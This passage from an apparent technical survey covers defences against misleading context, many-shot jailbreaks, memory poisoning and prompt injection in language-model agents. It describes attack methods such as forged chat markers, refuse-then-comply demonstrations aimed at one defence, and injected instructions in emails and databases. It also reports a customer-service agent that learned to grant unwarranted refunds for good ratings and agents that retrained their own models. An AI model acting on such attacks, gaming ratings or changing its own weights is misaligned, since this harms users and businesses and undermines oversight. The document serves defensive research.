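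The method relies on the order in which a model processes its input. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and one can read off a provisional answer after each of them. Earlier work by Halawi and colleagues found that when the demonstrations carry wrong labels, the provisional answer is often best somewhere in the middle and gets worse in the later layers. Stopping early can therefore avoid some of the harm. Wynn and colleagues stop at the first layer l whose confidence,

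C_l = max_k p_l(k | x, c),

reaches a threshold λ. Here x is the question, c is the context and k runs over the possible answers. If no layer is confident enough, the system discards the context and gives the zero-shot answer. It ignores the first half of the layers, which are often confident and wrong.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of questions with known answers y and a mixture of good and bad contexts. For each question, Wynn and colleagues compute how much worse the answer with context is than the answer without it:

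ℓ_c(λ) = ℓ(answer with context, y) − ℓ(zero-shot answer, y).

For right-or-wrong questions this is 1 if the context spoiled a correct answer, −1 if it rescued a wrong one, and 0 if it made no difference. The risk R(λ) is the average of ℓ_c over all questions and contexts. A statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test then selects a threshold λ̂ for which

P(R(λ̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, the owner can be 90% confident that context reduces the number of correct answers by at most five per hundred on average. Learn-then-Test requires losses between 0 and 1, and earlier researchers met this requirement by counting every negative loss as zero. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to (ℓ_c + 1)/2 and the limit to (ε + 1)/2, so helpful contexts can still offset harmful ones.

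They tested the method on eight classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics, using four Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested it on SQuAD 2.0, which asks for short answers about a passage, using the older T5-Large. Measured risk stayed within the chosen limit for every task and model, including in tests where 90% of the contexts were misleading. With the rescaling, the classification models ran 53% fewer layers on average at ε = 0.05 than with the earlier method. On SQuAD, the system fell back on the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with useful ones. When it did so for misleading passages, the zero-shot answer was better 71% of the time.

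The guarantee covers only the average loss, however, so it can hold even when some contexts do serious harm. Suppose half the contexts are helpful and raise accuracy by 20 points, and the other half are harmful and lower it by 25. The average loss is only 2.5 points, which satisfies a limit of five. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee anything for harmful contexts alone or for a particular worst-case prompt. The bound also requires that contexts in use come from the same distribution as the calibration set, which is no longer true if an attacker writes new kinds of contexts.

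The baseline suits some tasks better than others. A model can usually judge the sentiment of a film review without examples, but the shop's assistant cannot tell a customer where a parcel is without reading the order record.

### Training against many-shot prompts

Safety training barely changed the exponent of the many-shot power law in Anil and colleagues' experiments, but a later result on a smaller model is more encouraging. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples: attacks that end in a proper refusal or a polite answer, ordinary conversations, and number sequences for the model to continue. They also cleaned the input. Chat systems mark which parts of the context come from the user and which from the assistant, and an attacker can imitate those markers to fake a history of bad answers. Cleaning removes the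 imitations, so the attacker has to invent other labels, as half of the training attacks did.

After fine-tuning, adding demonstrations had less effect on the likelihood of a harmful answer in all four sets of attacks, and in three of them it no longer raised that likelihood. The change was clearest in a test with 48 demonstrations of an assistant insulting its user, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 4% of the original model's replies appropriate and 100% of the fine-tuned model's. On the three sets of harmful questions, the share judged appropriate rose from 56–79% to 96–99%. With cleaning alone, nearly all replies to the harmful questions were appropriate, but only 27% of replies to the insult prompts were.

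Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from Anil and colleagues' partly because they trained on attacks with invented labels. They also suspect that cleaning looked so effective because a model this small has trouble recognizing that unfamiliar labels mark a conversation. If so, a larger model would benefit less from cleaning.

The fine-tuning had small but measurable drawbacks. The fine-tuned model was as good as the original at learning a new rule from up to 64 examples, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which is within the margin of error. It also refused fewer harmless requests. In long, friendly conversations, however, AI judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18% to 23%. The judges did not consider the fine-tuned model's replies inappropriate, so the difference was mainly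 in style.

These experiments fitted within 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful questions the slope was still negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which is far fewer than many current models accept.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeEnd, a method that works without changing the model's weights. It appends one fixed example, a harmful question followed by a refusal, after the user's request. Chen and colleagues arrived at this method by tracking the model's internal representation of one harmful question as demonstrations accumulated. The representation lay among those of other harmful requests after one demonstration, but among those of harmless requests after 16. Like Millière, they treat demonstrations as temporary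 fine-tuning, and they add the refusal as a step in the opposite direction.

SafeEnd cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack across two benchmarks from 76.7% to 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Two methods that retrain the model lowered Llama's rate only to about 30% and 33%. SafeEnd also worked on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose weights are private. On one benchmark, it cut the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that gradually escalates a conversation, from 100% to 0% against GPT-4o. On Llama and Qwen, the protection held at 256 demonstrations.

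The measured loss of utility is very small. Llama's average over seven ordinary benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds. Llama's refusals of harmless requests barely changed (9.0% to 9.2% on one test), but Qwen's doubled on another test, from 1.6% to 3.2%.

It is less clear why one refusal should outweigh 256 harmful answers. If every demonstration were an equal step of fine-tuning, one refusal would cancel roughly one harmful answer. Chen and colleagues argue that refusals produce an unusually strong and concentrated step because safety training has already taught the model to refuse. But the effect depends heavily on the refusal's position. On one benchmark, many-shot attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the safety example at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. A simpler explanation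 is that the model gives great weight to whatever comes last in the context.

The attacks in this comparison were also designed without SafeEnd in mind. Someone who knew about it could write demonstrations in which the assistant first refuses and then answers anyway. SafeEnd also depends on in-context learning, since the model has to learn from the appended example, so a developer who weakened that ability in general might weaken this defence too.

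### The parts of a model that learn from context

To weaken in-context learning inside a model, a developer would need to know which components produce it. Researchers look for them by ablation, which means disabling a component, often by replacing its output with an average, and measuring what the model can no longer do.

The best-known candidates are induction heads, attention heads that search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "Kettles" followed "Acme" once, an induction head makes "Kettles" more likely the next time "Acme" appears. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, disabled a small number of these heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Performance on abstract pattern puzzles fell by up to about 32%, close to random, and on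 language tasks the models did little better with examples than without them.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) traced much of in-context learning to function vector heads, which produce a compact encoding of the task that the demonstrations illustrate, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding that encoding to a model's calculations can make the model perform the task even when the demonstrations have scrambled answers. Function vector heads are mostly distinct from induction heads, but induction heads tend to score fairly high as function vector heads too, so an experimenter who removes induction heads may accidentally damage function vector heads.

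Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads and function vector heads separately, each time sparing the strongest heads of the other kind, in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In the models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed learning from demonstrations about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads did much more harm, and the difference grew with model size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms that function vector heads matter more, but reports that induction heads matter more than usual in models that gained layers during training or that run the same layers repeatedly. The right heads to target may therefore depend on how a developer built the model.

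Other components also contribute. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "context matching" heads, which help induction heads choose the earlier passage that fits the current one. Removing them also impaired in-context learning far more than removing random heads did. Ablation is a crude form of control because in-context learning depends on several mechanisms. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads easily broke Llama 3.1 8B, and concludes that controlling a model this way is difficult.

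Disabling a head can also have surprising effects. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Disabling the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. This is close to the worst result for safety, because a model could lose the ability to repeat an order number exactly while still conveying dangerous instructions in paraphrase.

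A developer also cannot measure a model's in-context learning ability by counting its induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate component for copying. These models copied better than ordinary models, even though they had 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

### Changing how the ability develops

A developer could train a model so that fewer of these heads form, instead of disabling them in a finished model. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* with a method called HAPAX. In ordinary training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. HAPAX withholds that feedback wherever the model could have copied the answer, which it defines as any position where the same pair of tokens has already appeared in the context. For example, the second time "Acme Kettles"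 occurs in a document, the model gets no feedback on its prediction of "Kettles".

The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens for a model with a billion parameters. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. The drop depended on which tokens were excluded, not just how many. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy was 93.7% in the ordinary model, 93.5% in a model that received no feedback on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, and 13.3% under HAPAX.

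The HAPAX model could still infer a rule from examples. On 34 tasks in which the model must produce something new (for example, "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:"), it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When no demonstration contained the right answer, the HAPAX model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%, because the ordinary model could no longer gain points by copying a label it had just seen. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The absolute scores are low because the models are small and had little training.

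Copying and rule-learning are therefore at least partly separable, which is useful to know for control. However, HAPAX removes copying, and developers have more reason to fear rule-learning. In a many-shot attack, the final harmful answer usually does not appear in the context. The model picks up the rule "answer whatever the user asks" and applies it to a new question, which is closer to the ability that HAPAX preserves. Losing copying also makes the model worse. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's average prediction error on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the baseline model, which means it gave the correct token about a third of the probability that the baseline did. Among tasks that require extracting an answer from the context, it also did worse on nearly all of those where the difference was statistically significant.

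In some experiments, in-context learning weakens without any such intervention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) states that if a model can solve a task either from its context or by memorizing the answers in its weights, it first uses the context and then gradually switches to its weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduces this switch in a small network that learns to label images. The network first used the image-label pairs in its context. Later, it relied mainly on pairs it had seen in training, although it still used the labels in the context as hints.

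Whether longer training weakens in-context learning depends on the task. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) finds the same fading when a model classifies handwritten characters, but when a model fits wave-shaped curves, it comes to rely on the context only late in training. All of these results come from small models trained on artificial problems. A language model trained on ordinary text also keeps benefiting from its context, because every new document contains names and facts that it could not have memorized. Yin and Steinhardt saw accuracy from demonstrations rise gradually throughout training in Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

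### Making the model trust its training more

Companies already weaken the influence of context somewhat when they turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares models before and after instruction tuning and finds that the tuned versions are worse at adapting to examples when a task requires them to depart from their usual output. Examples can still bring out the tuned models' general skills.

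The strength of this effect depends on the training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), researchers trained models to favour one side of each of six pairs of opposing perspectives, then used the context to steer them towards the other side. The models were easy to steer at first but became progressively harder to steer as training continued, including in subject areas that the training had not covered. The effect was also stronger when the training allowed the model to move further from its original version. A developer could therefore control the effect by adjusting how long the training lasts and how far it lets the model move. But the training had nothing to do with harm, and the models lost a legitimate ability to present another point of view on request.

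Instruction tuning made models less likely to accept a bare false statement, but they still usually accepted one supported by a longer passage. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave models false statements such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball" and measured how often the models followed them instead of what they had learned in training. In three families of models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, the base versions followed the false statement 65% to 87% of the time and the instruction-tuned versions 22% to 37%. When a longer passage supported the same falsehood, with details such as Messi's selection by an NBA team, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time.

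Pandere and colleagues also found that instruction tuning kept largely the same heads responsible but changed how strongly they acted. Suppressing five heads that favour the context reduced the raw models' acceptance of short false statements by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing five random heads in the later layers had almost no effect.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) comes even closer to the adjustable control that Anwar and colleagues had asked about. The researchers fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to follow or ignore a context on instruction, then searched for where each model represents that choice. In each model, they found that a single direction in the internal state of one layer represents it. Moving the state one way along that direction makes the model answer from the context ("Paris is in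 England"), and moving it the other way makes the model answer from what it learned in training. The same direction also worked in versions of the models without this fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues studied simple conflicts between facts. A direction that controls which country a model says Paris is in may not control whether the model imitates a run of harmful answers. Even if it did, a single setting would apply to everything in the context. If the shop reduced its assistant's reliance on context enough to resist a forged refund policy, the assistant would also ignore the real policy.

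## Limiting what enters the context: session length, memory and untrusted text

A shop that wants its assistant to follow the real refund policy and ignore a forged one can control what the model reads instead of changing the model. The developer can end conversations early, restrict what the system carries over between sessions, or separate text the model may obey from text it may only use as information. None of these methods requires access to the weights, so a company can use them with a model it rents from someone else.

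### Session length

Microsoft tried the simplest limit, on session length, in February 2023, soon after opening the chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, the chatbot could become repetitive or give answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. *Bing Unbound* describes a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and claimed that the reporter's marriage was loveless. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

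The company then capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. At the end of each session, the user had to clear the context and start again. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many testers still asked for longer chats. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and it later added a turn counter to show users how close they were to the limit. *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) lists later increases to 10 turns per session on 8 March, 15 on 14 March and 20 on 27 March.

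By the end of March, the cap had passed the length at which the trouble first appeared. Microsoft was also adjusting the chatbot's behaviour and offering a choice of tones in those weeks, so it is hard to tell how much the cap achieved. Microsoft did acknowledge in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions, so the cap kept users closer to the conditions that testers had covered.

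Even a six-turn cap may be too long against a determined user. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models with up to 26 billion parameters on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user, and a separate classifier judged every reply. The first reply was safe 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st. Two-thirds to three-quarters of the total decline happened within six turns.

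The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversations went on, but the replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. They also warn that the classifier may have missed messages that pursued the harmful goal in mild wording. A cap on turns would not limit the length of a single message, which can hold hundreds of demonstrations.

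Models can also drift during a conversation when nobody is attacking them, and how much they drift depends partly on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal states over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness. Models can also drift back towards their default behavior. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models instructed to be cold became warmer over 100 turns. A developer might welcome that in a companion chatbot, but it means that an operator's instructions can also lose their effect.

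In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real programming sessions, some with more than a thousand user turns. At various points they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the measurement did not disturb the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to the usual assistant manner, and 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after a real session than after filler. For example, a model that normally denied having preferences might name a favourite programming language after a real session.

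That change is harmless in itself, but it was often there at the earliest point measured, so a moderately shorter session would not have avoided it. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the context with a summary, did not reliably reset it either. One short exchange reminding the model of its role did restore the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, although placebo controls suggest that the wording of the reminder mattered less than the interruption. Models also called tools more accurately when they continued a task with its history in place, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the retained information. A hard cap on session length discards that information, so a periodic reminder seems better for long tasks.

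### Persistent memory

Notes in persistent memory outlast the session. The system stores a note about what happened and retrieves it when a related request arrives. The model acts on the note, and the system records the result in a new one. A mistake recorded in one note can therefore lead the model to repeat it later.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's notes from legitimate work can weaken its refusals. They let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software repairs for three rounds and summarize the strategies it had used, then asked it for malicious code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues compared notes only with no notes at all, so some of the effect may come from having any coding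 material in the context. Ding and colleagues found that even unrelated coding sessions shifted a model's manner about as much as the original session did.

Another of their experiments resembles the shop's situation. A simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and kept a record of its actions and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings. In a larger set of 40 hand-written cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took such shortcuts against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time, but none of the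 models did so without memory.

An attacker can plant misleading records in a model's memory, which researchers call memory poisoning. The records need not be false. In *MemEvoBench*, a test of nine models, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed reliable notes with others that were mostly accurate but left out a warning, shifted a threshold or turned one good outcome into a general rule. For example, a user's consent to an old privacy policy might be recorded as consent to every later version. Each case ran for three rounds, and the model's answers were added to memory after each round. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions asking for advice.

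| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading memory | 67 | 55 | 55 |
| Misleading memory and feedback that rewards shortcuts | 66 | 72 | 80 |
| Misleading memory and safety instructions | 46 | 33 | 32 |
| Misleading memory and a tool for correcting it | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| No memory | 27 | 32 | 21 |

Xie and colleagues designed every case to mislead, so these rates are weak evidence of how often memory causes harm in ordinary use. The comparison between rows is more informative. Bad notes caused harm immediately, but the harm grew over time only when feedback rewarded it. Correcting the notes worked better than having no notes, though the models with the correction tool could also search the web, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

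Removing memory more than halved Gemini's unsafe answers to these questions in the first and last rounds, but it hardly helped in tasks that required tools. By the third round, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 89% of those tasks with or without memory, because the tools' results also contained the risky material. Without memory, customers must also repeat their preferences and agents must rediscover solutions. *MemEvoBench* scores only safety, so it does not measure these drawbacks.

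Other options keep some memory, and the refund experiment suggests how they could fail. Letting users inspect what the system has stored will catch a wrong address or an unwanted personal detail. It would probably have missed the harmful refund note, which was an accurate record that the agent gave a refund and the customer was pleased. Expiry limits how long a bad record can do harm, but this one did harm within ten rounds. Deleting the oldest notes first would have kept it and removed the notes from fifty earlier rounds of better conduct.

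Separating memories by task looks more promising for the coding agent. If the system had retrieved repair strategies only for repairs, they would not have been in the context when someone asked for malicious code. But the software would have to tell those requests apart, which may be hard because both are requests to write code. Requiring a person to approve each note before the system saves it would let them stop one incident from becoming a precedent. This suits a shop that saves a few policy notes a week, but not a background process that compiles memories from every chat, because a person who must approve hundreds of notes will stop reading them.

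An easier measure is to change how the model uses its notes. Shao and colleagues instructed the model to treat memories as references and to decide independently. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe conduct in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average, but neither returned to its original level. The developer can also limit the harm a bad memory can cause. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that a support assistant may draft the explanation of a refund while a separate check determines whether the refund is issued. The shop's assistant could then still learn the wrong lesson about refunds, but it could not pay them out.

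### Untrusted text

Emails, web pages and shared files can contain instructions that their reader never asked for. An assistant summarizing an inbox, for example, may find a message telling it to forward private mail to a stranger. Such a message is a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the assistant obeys. Developers can train models to ignore such text, or they can mark it as information only. Liu and colleagues' comparison of documents with demonstrations suggests that marking can help a good deal, but marking relies on behavior the model learned in training, which a new attack may get around.

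Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building less general agents, on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Their six designs apply this principle with varying strictness.

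| Design | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot respond to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | An injection can still change the content of an email that the plan sends |
| Map and reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still get itself misclassified |
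| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | The planner must work without seeing the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, which then runs on the untrusted data | An injection can still change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The final reply cannot draw on the deleted wording |

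The action selector would suit much of the shop's work, such as sending a link to a customer's last order. Context minimization is the defense against manipulation by the customer. If someone asks for a quote and slips in an argument for a huge discount, the argument is removed before the model writes its reply, so the customer just gets the quote.

### One request, step by step

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, combines the dual-model design with labels on every piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) announced its release in the company's toolkit for building agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service.

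1. The planning model reads the request, which carries the label "trusted", and calls the tool that fetches three emails.
2. The text of the emails is untrusted. The software stores it under a name, such as `#read_emails_0`, and shows the planner only the name.
3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize `#read_emails_0`. The software stores the summary under another name and labels it untrusted too.
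4. The planner calls the messaging tool. It takes the recipient from the user's request and gives the name of the summary in place of a message.
5. The software checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from trusted text. It then replaces the name with the summary and sends it.

If one of the emails contains an injection, only the second model reads it. That model can write a bad or empty summary, but it cannot contact anyone.

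The labels follow a simple rule. Write T for trusted and U for untrusted, and let ⊔ stand for combining two sources. Then T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U, so a single untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. In its strict form, the policy allows a consequential call to a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ only if

ℓ(f) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T,

where ℓ(f) is the label of the decision to call the tool and the other terms are the labels of the arguments. FIDES can relax this for a particular argument, which is why the untrusted summary could go out. A second set of labels records who may read each item. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both.

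### What still gets through

Even a fixed plan can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that lets the tool-less model see private notes while it drafts a reply. An injection cannot add an action to the plan, but it can make the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends. Labels on the data prevent this, but they may not prevent a subtler leak, in which the plan takes one of two branches depending on the model's answer. If an injection makes that answer depend on the notes, an outsider who sees which branch ran learns one bit about them. Costa and colleagues accept leaks of this kind because preventing them would mean blocking almost all outgoing messages after the agent had read something private.

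Larger gaps appear when agents work in teams. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied CaMeL, a 2025 system whose planner writes a complete Python program before it sees any data. Each agent was secure alone, but when a coordinating agent pasted text from a database into its instructions to another agent, the second agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. An injection in the database could then add an action to the second agent's plan. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. Persistent memory needs labels too, because without one, a note based on a malicious email will look like the system's own record.

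### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured how much the restrictions reduced task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
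| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

When the researchers attacked the agents, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against either agent with checks. The checks had reduced the number of tasks completed, and hiding untrusted text from the planner recovered much of that loss, except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the named variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

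More recent models also lose less task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels for instructions and data lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

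Stronger models also gain less from these defenses, at least on the tests. In a version of AgentDojo for teams, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it, and to zero with the separate channels. But without these defenses, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues still advise against relying on the model alone, because the benchmark's attacks do not adapt to the model, and a large public competition in 2026 produced successful injections against every frontier model tested.

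### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some of the lost tasks will not come back with better models. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one course of action completes it whatever the data turn out to be. Let D be the set of possible states of the user's inbox, files and accounts, and let S(d) be the set of action sequences, including the final answer, that complete the task in state d. The task is data-independent if

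⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence belongs to every S(d). Forwarding the three latest emails qualifies, because the planner can pass them on unseen. "Do the tasks on my to-do list" does not, because the right actions depend on the list.

In AgentDojo, data-dependent tasks made up 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but about 43% of those in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. FIDES blocked these tasks, as its designers intended. A system that lets the text of a bill determine a payment will also act on a forged bill, unless something other than the text establishes that the bill is genuine.

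Narrow questions make some of these tasks possible. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email, the tool-less model can be restricted to answering yes or no when asked whether there is such a request, and the planner can safely see that answer. The planner then has the details extracted into the calendar form without reading them. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among k prepared actions carries at most log₂ k bits, so an attacker's influence stays small as long as the list is short. However, the developer or the planner must think of every action beforehand. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In other cases an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones,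 and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

Otherwise a person has to approve the action. People tend to click through approval requests when they get them often, so the number of requests matters as well as the number of completed tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the share of consequential actions that an agent can take securely without asking anyone. The paper's agent uses labels like those in FIDES and takes the security policy into account when it plans. On AgentDojo and a second benchmark, it needed fewer approvals and completed as many tasks.

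## Freezing the weights after release

An operator who controls the context decides what a model reads in each session. Whether to let that use change the model's weights is a separate decision, and nearly all developers of large language models have so far chosen not to. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains*, attribute this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new task alters weights that older skills depend on.

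Updating a model can make it forget much of what it learned earlier. In one experiment in *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), after five further updates, a model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first. Replaying a sample of the earlier material with each new batch raised this to 84.8%, but it requires the developer to keep the old material and pay to train on it again. Updates can also make a model worse at recalling facts they were not meant to change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on facts that had changed in Wikipedia from month to month. With a method meant to keep the model close to its earlier answers, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 after the first update to 0.15 after the third, where 1 is perfect.

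Giving each customer a separately updated model would also be expensive, because the company would have to store, run and test every version.

Continual learning would keep a model up to date and adapt it to its user, but Goemans and colleagues warn that it could also make a safe model unsafe, either because malicious users feed it bad data or because new training accidentally erases its safety training. Microsoft ran into the first problem in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversations. Users bombarded Tay with abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day because it was posting racist messages. Some of the worst messages were ones that users had told Tay to repeat, so the episode is better evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a system that learns from them than of how quickly a model's weights would drift.

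A freeze also has to prevent the model from changing its own weights. The security company Irregular reported in 2026 that AI agents had retrained their own models during maintenance work.

### What a sign-off refers to

The safety case for freezing follows from the CodeBot example, in which the evaluators' report stopped describing the model once its weights changed. Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that this loss of certification is the main drawback of updating a deployed model, and that computing time matters less. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, a report from people who tried to make it misbehave, customers' own compatibility tests and sometimes an outside body's approval. All of these apply to the exact weights that were released. If the developer retrains the model to add one corrected specification, the weights change and someone has to repeat the testing and approval.

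Fixed weights also help after an accident. Investigators can run the same model on the same input, and an operator who suspects that a new version is at fault can go back to the old one.

### Learning inside the rounding error

Liu, Lu and colleagues looked for a way to teach a model new facts without changing the file that the approvals refer to. Their method uses the rounding that developers apply when they compress a model. In a 4-bit release, each weight is stored as a code aᵢ between 0 and 15, and each block of weights shares a scale s. The software recovers the weight as

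ŵᵢ = s·L[aᵢ],

where L is a fixed table of 16 levels. A whole range of slightly different weights would round to the same code. Liu, Lu and colleagues call this range a cell, and they store new knowledge by moving weights within their cells.

1. For each weight, the software works out the cell and trims 1% of its width from each end as a safety margin. The distance from ŵᵢ to the nearer edge is the weight's room, Mᵢ.
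2. Training adjusts two thin matrices, A and B, which set the weights that the model will actually use:

   W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(γ·BAᵀ).

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and γ is a fixed number. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so training cannot move any weight further than its room.
3. The software rounds W again with the original scales and compares every code with the released file.
4. The developer ships the original file unchanged and a small file containing the update. Deleting the small file restores the original model exactly.

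Published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts with the method, and all the codes matched. The only failures occurred in two long sequences of updates, where one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update.

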